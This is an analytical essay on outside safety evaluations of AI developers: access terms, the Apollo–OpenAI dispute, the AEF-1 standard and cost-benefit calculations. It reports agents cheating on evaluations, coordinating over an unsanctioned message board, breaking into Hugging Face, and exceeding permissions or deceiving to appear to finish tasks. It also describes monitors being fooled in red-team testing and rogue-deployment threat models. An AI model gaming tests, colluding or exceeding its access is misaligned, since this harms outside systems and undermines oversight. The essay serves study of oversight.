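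Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is mostly supplementation. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a future system card that listed Goodfire as an independent assessor would mislead readers about what it had done. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though OpenAI's interest shows how close the two companies' work has become.

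### Short of the pledge

Transluce acknowledged in its announcement that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and called the pilot a first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. None of the groups could read Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. Von Arx wanted evaluators to interview employees because "they help you find your blind spots". Evaluators who can request documents but can't question employees have to know in advance what to request.

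OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and can get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, called the access deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. That description has some merit, since METR will be able to sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which many OpenAI employees presumably can't do. In that respect the assessors may have more access than an ordinary employee, but they aren't free to follow a lead wherever it goes.

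Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, because the questions are valuable and nobody was forcing OpenAI to run the pilots, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its promises under the White House accord, which he finds plausible, but did not mention the pledge of 12 September. This looks to him like a retreat from the stronger promise to the weaker one, though he hopes he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to full access. His reading of the November terms seems fair. If it is, a reader who remembered Altman's words and saw the word "embedded" in OpenAI's announcement could easily make the mistake of thinking that OpenAI had kept the September promise.

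### The dispute with Apollo

The pilot with Apollo ran into trouble within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's account a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking.

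So they disagree about whether the narrow scope was the whole assignment or only the beginning. The announcement gives some help here. OpenAI had asked Apollo to assess four claims, in two stages:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
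4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Access to one part of one model's training would mainly help evaluators check the claim about incentives, and only for that part. They would learn very little about what other models had done during internal use. Chen's reply would make sense if OpenAI planned to start small and widen the access later. But the access OpenAI had announced for the first stage already included several models, public and unreleased, along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. If Meinke described the offer correctly, it fell short of even that first stage. Chen says Meinke did not, but in the parts of the reply that Faisal quotes, Chen does not explain what OpenAI had intended instead.

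Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo quoted by Faisal, it argued that OpenAI was offering less than it had announced, that the announcement had already fallen short of Altman's pledge, and that the access was "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Nightingale isn't one of the assessors, so it presumably learned about the offer from others. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. It also reports that Apollo had said before the dispute that the pilot's terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo conceded the same point in the title of its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*.

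Chen's complaint about the timing also shows that OpenAI announced the programme, and so got the public benefit, while it was still negotiating how much Apollo could see. Transluce's six weeks had barely started when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, responded to a question from Axios about the dispute by saying that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

Apollo risked its relationship with OpenAI by complaining in public, which is some evidence that evaluators won't always keep quiet to protect their access. The complaint may also have been a negotiating tactic, as Chen implied, but readers still learned something about the pilot that neither company had included in its announcement.

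### What the pilots can show

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, appeared in the same month as the pledges and discusses how to make sure that evaluators' new access produces useful results. An evaluator who has just moved into a developer's office has not yet found anything out. In terms of the earlier calculation, a pilot that hasn't reported has an *s* of zero, and a reader who put the risk at 10 per cent before the announcement should leave it about there. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeating a test is particularly hard when the evidence comes from a private training run that only one outside group has seen.

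Once the pilots do report, their scope will limit how reassuring a clean result can be. Suppose a dangerous tendency is equally likely to arise in any of five parts of development, and leaves traces only in the part where it arose. An evaluator examines one of the five, with an 80 per cent chance of spotting the danger if it is there. Across all of development, the chance of detection is then only 16 per cent:

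| What the evaluator examines | Overall chance of detection (*s*) | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| One part in five | 0.16 | 8.5% |
| One part that holds half the risk | 0.4 | 6.3% |
| All five parts | 0.8 | 2.2% |

The middle row shows why the choice of part matters. METR's focus on the largest reinforcement learning run could be a good choice if misbehaviour is most likely to develop there. The calculation is also pessimistic in one respect, because a real tendency might leave traces in several places. But if OpenAI chooses the part and knows roughly where the problems are, a clean result could be even weaker evidence than the table suggests. The same concern applies to the "selected" evaluations that Transluce will review.

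Narrow access makes the pilots much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If Apollo found strong evidence that one part of one model's training had rewarded subversion, that would be alarming no matter how many other parts Apollo had never seen. Three of Apollo's four claims are that something is absent. Supporting any of these would need wide access, though a single good counterexample would be enough to refute it.

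A narrow question also needs less access than a broad one. Transluce could plausibly learn in six weeks whether particular OpenAI evaluations miss deception that its own tools can find. That would help readers judge the results OpenAI reports from those evaluations in later system cards, since it would give them some idea of *s* for tests the company runs itself. It would not tell them whether OpenAI's models are safe, which Transluce has not offered to determine.

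## Is imperfect outside work better than none?

Apollo Research joined OpenAI's pilot although the terms fell short of its own standard, and METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic suppress the review. Whether they were right to accept depends on what would have happened if they had refused. Those who favour taking part compare flawed scrutiny with no scrutiny, while critics compare it with the regulation or public pressure they think it displaces.

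### Why evaluators accept poor terms

Outsiders may find things a company has missed and publish things it would have kept to itself. The company's own staff may share its blind spots, and they rarely see inside rival companies.

Accepting poor terms may also help evaluators get better ones later. A company that has worked with METR once knows whether METR can keep a secret and how much damage a critical report does, and METR knows which records to ask for next time. Evaluators also need the practice, since nobody can learn to test companies' internal monitoring without access to it.

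If careful groups refuse the work, it may still go ahead, because a developer can hire a less careful group. Most readers of a system card won't notice the difference.

In 2026, METR published at least eleven pieces of work that depended on a developer's cooperation, so its record that year is a good test of these claims.

### What the outsiders found

The Frontier Risk Report, published in May, had the widest scope. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a rogue deployment, whether they might have a motive to, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

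METR judged agents' ability from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of agents. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgement and stealth. METR judged motive from incidents in system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or went beyond their permissions to finish them or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

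A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model to test the safeguards. The researcher could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher kept notes, much as models of the time had to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, and monitors that also covered those notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made stopping it a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

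No single company could have published this assessment, since none can see its rivals' private incidents. METR also says its broad access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation. About 700 of them joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. Their most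 common reason for joining was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it, and they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

This is useful because a break-in by hundreds of coordinated agents could easily look like a grab for power. The agents' reasoning mostly indicates that they were trying to pass a test, so the cause may lie in how OpenAI trains and scores its models. Greenblatt also reports that an internal model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Even a perfect pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore have missed the model that did most of the damage.

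But the investigation was much narrower than the incident. OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The investigators' remit did not include how well the safeguards had worked, how far the breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help.

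METR had set out a more ambitious plan in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably address the cause. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI produced roughly those facts.

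The Frontier Risk Report had warned that this kind of danger was growing, although agents misusing an evaluation their company started are not quite a rogue deployment. In this case at least, outside work improved public understanding but did not prevent harm.

METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment is a harder test of the argument for taking part, because the reviewers had such poor access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the company's August risk report, and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods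 would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR's reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable a picture and no way of finding out. The review corrected that, even though it was light and subject to a veto. METR agreed that the risk was low because the models had limited ability, which is reassuring only until they improve. A reader who remembers the conclusion but not the reason will soon be relying on an argument that no longer holds.

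The timing depends on the pace of Anthropic's research, which METR estimated in November at about twice the earlier rate. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. This ambiguity makes an outside estimate less precise but arguably more valuable, because a company can choose the interpretation it finds most comfortable without lying.

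Preparing for an outside check can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during evaluations. Anthropic had disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August because it was assembling material to share with METR, which included transcripts the earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR did not discover the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might not have found it without METR's involvement.

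### Did the terms improve?

Anthropic's record fits fairly well with the argument that each engagement leads to better terms for the next. METR criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report, then wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected in the public version, so Anthropic was apparently willing to revise its argument. Anthropic still had a veto over the October misalignment review, but its reviewers expected different terms in future. Anthropic mentioned the past year's reviews when it announced the employee-like access that month.

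OpenAI's terms also became more generous. In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside the company. In August, its researchers were reading raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses. The November pilot gave METR a chance to study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a subject close to the question about causes that the Hugging Face investigation had left out.

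But the break-in could also explain much of this. NPR notes that Altman's promise came after details of the attack had alarmed the field and public worry about catastrophic risk had grown. Public fear may have done more to win access than years of cooperation. Probably both contributed, since the companies could not have let METR in so quickly if it had lacked experienced staff and rules for handling secrets. Progress can also be reversed, as Apollo found when it argued with OpenAI over the scope of its pilot.

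Decent evidence suggests that evaluators gain skill with practice. METR tested Anthropic's monitoring in March and OpenAI's in October, and found new weaknesses both times. It is much harder to tell whether practice improved the second test, because one company's system may have been stronger than the other's.

The claim that somebody worse would replace a careful evaluator is the least tested of the four, because METR has not publicly withdrawn, so nobody has seen who would take its place. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the hope for better terms. METR can bargain for those only if its refusal would hurt the developer, and a developer that could easily replace METR would lose little. The replacement argument is strongest where the public can't tell a good evaluator from a poor one but the developer can.

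### What taking part may cost

Some critics worry that outside work can displace regulation without achieving what regulation would. In a September essay, Gyges, who writes an AI newsletter, argued that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that suggesting otherwise "looks like an attempt to evade oversight" and to sabotage it in general. Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, whereas companies can't opt out of real regulation. Gyges calls the proposal a "fig leaf" and says that societies usually let industries regulate themselves only where regulation would raise free speech questions, as with age ratings for films and games.

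Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced its October terms. Those terms, which include the end of Anthropic's veto, address some of the criticism but not the point about authority. The evidence also doesn't support Gyges's claim that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is a "malicious lie", since Amodei may have meant only that the evaluators would sit among the staff.

A shortage of staff is a more practical worry. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees, many of whom don't work on evaluations, while Anthropic employs thousands. Money is less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If only a few dozen people can do this work well, narrow pilots take up time they could spend helping a government build its own capacity. But METR has also been hiring new researchers from doctoral programmes, which adds to the supply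 of trained people a future regulator could recruit.

To deal with part of this problem, Leicht suggests separating testing from politics. Evaluators would become stricter for-profit businesses with less of a mission, while government institutes and civil society groups would commission their work and decide where to use it. This would direct scarce staff towards the questions the public wants answered, and evaluators would no longer argue for laws that create demand for their services. However, a business with no mission might be even more willing to accept a developer's poor terms, unless someone else was paying.

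Some campaigners against superintelligence make the more basic objection that outside testing puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because development continues until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They would make developers show that a model is safe before continuing. Reviews of risk reports partly meet this objection, since the developer has to make an argument and METR can call it inadequate. But when METR called an argument inadequate in October, nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to stop anything.

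Testing can also do harm directly. All four incidents Anthropic described happened in evaluations built by the same partner, where a setup mistake had connected the models to the open internet. UK AISI has reported a separate incident of unsanctioned behaviour in its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5. Developers' internal tests go wrong too, as OpenAI's did in July, so these cases don't show that outsiders are more careless. But even a test with little chance of finding anything carries a risk of harm.

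Announcing a partnership with outside researchers may calm critics, but publishing an alarming result from one evidently doesn't. After the Hugging Face investigation, one commenter complained that OpenAI had demanded extremely restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation. A reader who saw only the word "independent" could well have thought that the investigators had examined the whole incident. But METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident in September. NPR reports that the November assessment of Anthropic raised concern about how close companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI, and that some people in the field called for new regulation.

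### Do developers offer testing instead of regulation?

According to Faisal, OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models and that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo. If accurate, this would strongly support the critics. But while Faisal quotes OpenAI's executives on the dispute with Apollo, he gives no quotation or named source for these claims, so the article isn't enough to establish OpenAI's position.

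OpenAI is more modest in its playbook for outside evaluations, where it says they provide "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which speaks for the developers as a group, similarly writes that third-party assessments can "complement and support" a company's own. Neither says that testing should replace a law. But the Forum repeatedly limits its support to assessments "where appropriate", and in the practice it describes, the companies decide when that is.

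Outside work could also take the place of legislation without anyone arguing that it should, if lawmakers see METR's staff at Anthropic and turn to something more urgent. The closest thing to an example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The government accepted a promise when it might have sought a legal requirement. That doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have passed a law, and Illinois passed its audit requirement even though voluntary testing was already common.

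The critics would have a much stronger case if they could show a developer opposing a particular bill by arguing that outsiders already test its models, or a legislator voting against one for that reason. The companies' documents on outside testing contain no example of either. There is a real risk that outside testing will take the place of legislation, but little evidence that it has.

### What companies did with the findings

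Outside work can prevent harm only if somebody acts on it. The best evidence on this is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. Stephen Casper and three colleagues published it in November 2026. Casper had earlier argued for giving evaluators white-box access.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in them. They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that the finding rested on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' published safety frameworks. Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in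 advance.

The researchers then looked for each company's response. To count, a response had to be a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. For 154 of the 179 significant findings, or 86 per cent, they found no such response.

Governments did little more. The researchers documented policymakers using 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, but only one case involved binding action. This gives little support to the hope that evaluations will lead to regulation, though it doesn't show that evaluations prevent it, since the researchers did not examine what lawmakers would have done without them.

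The 86 per cent may include warnings that companies acted on. A company can fix a problem without announcing it, perhaps because a public description would help attackers or because lawyers advise against it. It can also announce the fix without saying who found the problem. Cotra writes that after the incidents of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety. That is a major step, but it would count in the Belfer study only if a company had tied it to a particular outside finding.

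The figure is not a success rate for invited evaluators either. The reports include work by academics who may have had no contact with the company, and a developer is presumably more likely to act on a message from an evaluator it is already working with. Some findings may also concern models the company had replaced before the report came out.

The true share of effective fixes could even be below 14 per cent, because a documented response may not work. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final version worked, even though this response is about as well documented as any. The Belfer Center researchers therefore conclude only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that people can attribute and check.

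### How much extra reliance would cancel the benefit?

The arguments on both sides meet in a short calculation. Suppose a dangerous release would do one unit of harm if nobody outside the company had tested it. An outside test catches a share *s* of dangerous releases, and the developer fixes a share *r* of the ones it catches. The fixed releases do no harm. The rest, a share 1 − *sr*, stay dangerous. Because outsiders tested the model, people rely on it more, and this multiplies the harm from each remaining release by *k*. Total harm is now *k*(1 − *sr*), so the test helps only if

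*k* < 1 / (1 − *sr*)

For example, if the test catches 20 per cent of dangerous releases and the developer fixes them all, 80 per cent remain. Harm falls as long as reliance on the test makes the remaining releases less than 1.25 times as harmful. If the developer fixes only 14 per cent of the releases the test catches, 97.2 per cent of dangerous releases remain, and harm falls only if reliance makes them less than about 1.03 times as harmful.

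| Share the test catches (*s*) | Limit on *k* if the developer fixes 14% | Limit on *k* if it fixes half | Limit on *k* if it fixes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.13 | 1.67 | 5 |

Suppose harm rises in proportion to use. At a limit of 1.03, the test would do more harm than good if trust in METR's name on the system card led customers to use a dangerous model just 5 per cent more. With a strong test and a developer that fixes everything, use could rise almost fivefold before that happened.

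How often a test leads to a fix also matters more than one might expect. A test that catches a fifth of dangerous releases and always leads to a fix prevents more harm than one that catches four fifths but leads to a fix only 14 per cent of the time. Much of the debate about outside evaluation concerns access, which mainly raises *s*. If the low estimate of *r* is right, making companies respond deserves at least as much effort as improving access.

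Both *k* and *r* are very uncertain. Nobody has measured *k*, and the trust experiments that could help have yet to appear. The 14 per cent used for *r* is the share of significant findings with a documented response, which may be far from the share of dangerous releases that developers fix. If companies fixed half of the 154 findings that have no documented response, *r* would be about 57 per cent and the limit for the weak test would be about 1.13. The table shows what follows from different assumptions but doesn't establish which assumptions are correct.

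*k* can also be less than 1. Readers who learn that UK AISI broke a model's safeguards may use the model more carefully, in which case the test helps even if the developer fixes nothing. The formula treats a dangerous release that the test caught but the developer didn't fix like one that the test missed. That is too pessimistic if the evaluator publishes. Suppose a public warning halves the harm from releases that were caught but not fixed, while misplaced trust raises the harm only from releases that were missed. With *r* at 14 per cent, the limit on that misplaced trust rises from 1.03 to 1.14 for the weak test, and from 1.13 to about 3.3 for the strong one. So an evaluator's freedom to publish bad results can matter a great deal even when the developer does nothing about them.

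The calculation can also include the critics' point about regulation. If outside testing delays a law that would have prevented a fifth of the harm, the harm is 1.25 times what it would have been with the law. That increase exactly cancels the benefit of a test that catches a fifth of dangerous releases and gets them all fixed. So the two sides can agree about every detail of METR's work and still disagree about whether METR should do it. A critic who thinks a good law was close should demand much more from voluntary testing than someone who thinks Congress would have done nothing.

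The calculation leaves out the harm that testing itself can do and the benefits beyond a single release, such as better methods or the discovery that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had seemed. These could easily outweigh the effect on that release, especially for early work in a new field.

### When each side is right

Taking part is better than abstaining when the evaluator can publish bad news, somebody acts on it, and the field's failure would not lead to a serious law. METR's November assessment of Anthropic meets the publication condition reasonably well despite the redactions, because its main conclusions reached the public and added to the calls for regulation. A narrow pilot can also meet that condition if the evaluators say how narrow it was. Weak tests are acceptable under these conditions if readers know they are weak.

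The critics are right when the company's benefit comes from announcing the work and little depends on the result. Such a test has a low *s*, leads to few fixes, and carries a well-known name that makes people more confident. It is worse if the announcement persuades lawmakers to wait. The Hugging Face investigation could have had this effect if the investigators had not stated what OpenAI excluded from its scope. An evaluator that can't publish and can't tell whether the company has fixed anything has no good way of knowing whether its work does more good than harm, and refusing may be more useful.

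## How have outside organisations tried to avoid lending false credit?

Since 2024, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and others have tried to stop readers from trusting their work too much. They have said that they are not auditors, refused developers' money, published the terms they worked under, or declined to reach a conclusion. These safeguards work fairly well for people who read an evaluator's own report, but less well for people who see only a developer's announcement or a news summary.

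### Disclaiming the role of auditor

METR published a correction after some people had come to believe, by 2024, that it had official oversight of all the leading AI companies and would speak up if it saw anything alarming. It said it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude, and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Its early work consisted of informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a release decision, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR wanted to develop methods that governments, companies or other outside groups could use, which didn't require it to be an auditor.

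A statement like this makes it harder for a developer to pass off a pilot as an audit, but it goes out of date as the evaluator's role changes. METR has since attached narrower warnings to particular projects. It wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

News coverage can still give readers the wrong idea of an outside organisation's role. When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace of research in November 2026, a news summary by AP (2026) attributed it to "an independent monitoring group". The description was roughly accurate, since METR staff had desks in Anthropic's offices by then, but a reader could easily assume that a monitoring group has the power to intervene.

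### Refusing payment

METR accepts no compensation for its model evaluations or risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce has also turned down payment for its OpenAI pilot. Anthropic agrees with part of the reasoning, saying that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

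Refusing money removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but other reasons can remain. No company paid for METR's Frontier Risk Report, yet METR disclosed that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. For example, it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. One reader commented that METR needs the relationship more than the companies need the evaluation.

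Free computing credits create a similar dependence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controlled the resources in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government institutes. It counted philanthropic grants as controlled by the evaluator, but computing credits as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources it ran on never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since the paper defines independence to include being able to continue without a provider's approval. The distinction is still useful for METR, which can spend a donor's grant on testing any model it chooses but can test an unreleased model only for as long as the developer allows.

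### The AEF-1 standard

Readers can't judge how much a clean result is worth if they can't see the evaluation's conditions. AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist, is meant to help with this. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also lists people who work at METR and SecureBio among AEF-1's authors, so evaluators largely wrote their own rules.

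The table lists the main conditions, as Adan and colleagues and Bak-Coleman describe them, and applies them to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example.

| Subject | What AEF-1 requires | METR and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Access | open-ended queries at least, ideally the model's internals | queries and raw reasoning, but not internals |
| Computing | enough for repeated and exploratory tests | METR generally uses free tokens from developers |
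| Time | enough for a thorough assessment | METR doesn't say how long it had |
| Analytic autonomy | evaluator decides the scope, methods and presentation of results | METR chose the test, but OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions |
| Control | developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Conflicts of interest | evaluator discloses relevant ones, including equity and simultaneous jobs | METR has disclosed social ties to AI companies' staff |
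| Method | evaluator explains how it did the work | METR explained its scoring and gave all three estimates |

AEF-1 sets a fairly low minimum for access, which an evaluator could meet with black-box access. It also requires "enough" time, which is easier to argue about than the 20 working days in the EU's Code of Practice. An evaluation can therefore satisfy AEF-1 and still have only a small chance of catching a real danger. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing, so it can't show which evaluators never got that access.

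The Forum names Transluce's evaluation of how models handle mental health, METR's Frontier Risk Report and SecureBio's published principles as early uses of the standard. Transluce will also use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Documenting conditions is probably the standard's most valuable use, because an honest account of poor conditions helps readers more than a claim to have met a minimum.

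Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. They ask only about simultaneous employment, and the rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, control an evaluator of Anthropic's models, although the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology are stricter, letting guideline panel members with ties to a competing drug's maker discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

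To show how serious the gaps in the AEF-1 checklist are, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

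AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers conflicts missing from the checklist. METR disclosed that one of its assessors was discussing a job with Anthropic, although the checklist didn't require it. But less conscientious evaluators need a checklist more. Adding questions about pending job offers and work in the past four years would be easy, and would make omissions harder to excuse.

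### How often reports describe their conditions

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best count of what evaluation reports disclose. An audit card is a structured summary of an evaluation's context that can stand alone or form part of a system card. The paper bases its template on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It then scores 20 reports on frontier models, published from 2023 to early 2025, giving 2 points for covering a subject comprehensively, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for omitting it.

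| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity, including how evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

Eighteen of the 20 reports acknowledged some limitations, but only seven gave even minimal information about access and resources, and only three about integrity. At that time, evaluators and developers were fairly willing to admit that a test was imperfect, but they rarely described the terms on which it took place, which often explain the imperfections.

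Outside evaluators did only a little better than developers. The seven reports from METR, UK AISI and Apollo Research averaged about 1.0 across all subjects, compared with 0.8 for the 13 developers' documents, and all seven got zero for integrity. Practice could also vary a lot within one organisation, with averages from 0.56 to 1.44 for four Google DeepMind documents.

The scores measure only what a report discloses, so a poor evaluation would score well if the report described it frankly. The sample also ends about ten months before AEF-1 appeared, and practice has improved since then in at least some cases. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic includes a section on its process and conflicts of interest, which would presumably have scored above zero.

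### Explaining what a developer removed

A report can look complete even when its most important evidence is missing. The terms of Transluce's OpenAI pilot therefore allow Transluce to tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The pilot hasn't yet produced a report, so METR's work is a better test of this safeguard.

METR began by listing redactions. After its evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR employee, did this in a comment on LessWrong. The redactions covered details of the checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report to the company. Sato said that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. Later that year, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2025) went further and judged the company's own redactions. It found them justified on balance and accurately marked in the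 public version.

But a developer could avoid scrutiny of its redactions by leaving sensitive evidence out of its report from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on. The report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, but gave the public only summaries of the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

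METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research was the hardest test of the safeguard because it was heavily redacted. METR disclosed the extent of the redactions at the top and described every one that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence well.

### Keeping editorial control

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, direct contact with company boards and protection from retaliation. It also calls for companies to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder to pass off one favourable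 opinion as the view of the whole field.

METR had editorial control over the Frontier Risk Report, and the participating companies had no right to approve it. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

METR's account shows why editorial control isn't enough. Any company could leave the project without the public finding out, as long as it left before approving any of its non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, seen that its results were bad, and left, the published report would have looked the same and given too favourable a picture of the industry. METR disclosed this option, which at least warns readers not to assume that the four participants are typical.

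METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR lists these omissions among the ways its relationships with companies affected the work, though leaving out weak claims is also normal editing. Avoiding comparisons has a clearer drawback, because a company has less reason to fix weak safeguards if customers can't tell that its rivals' are better.

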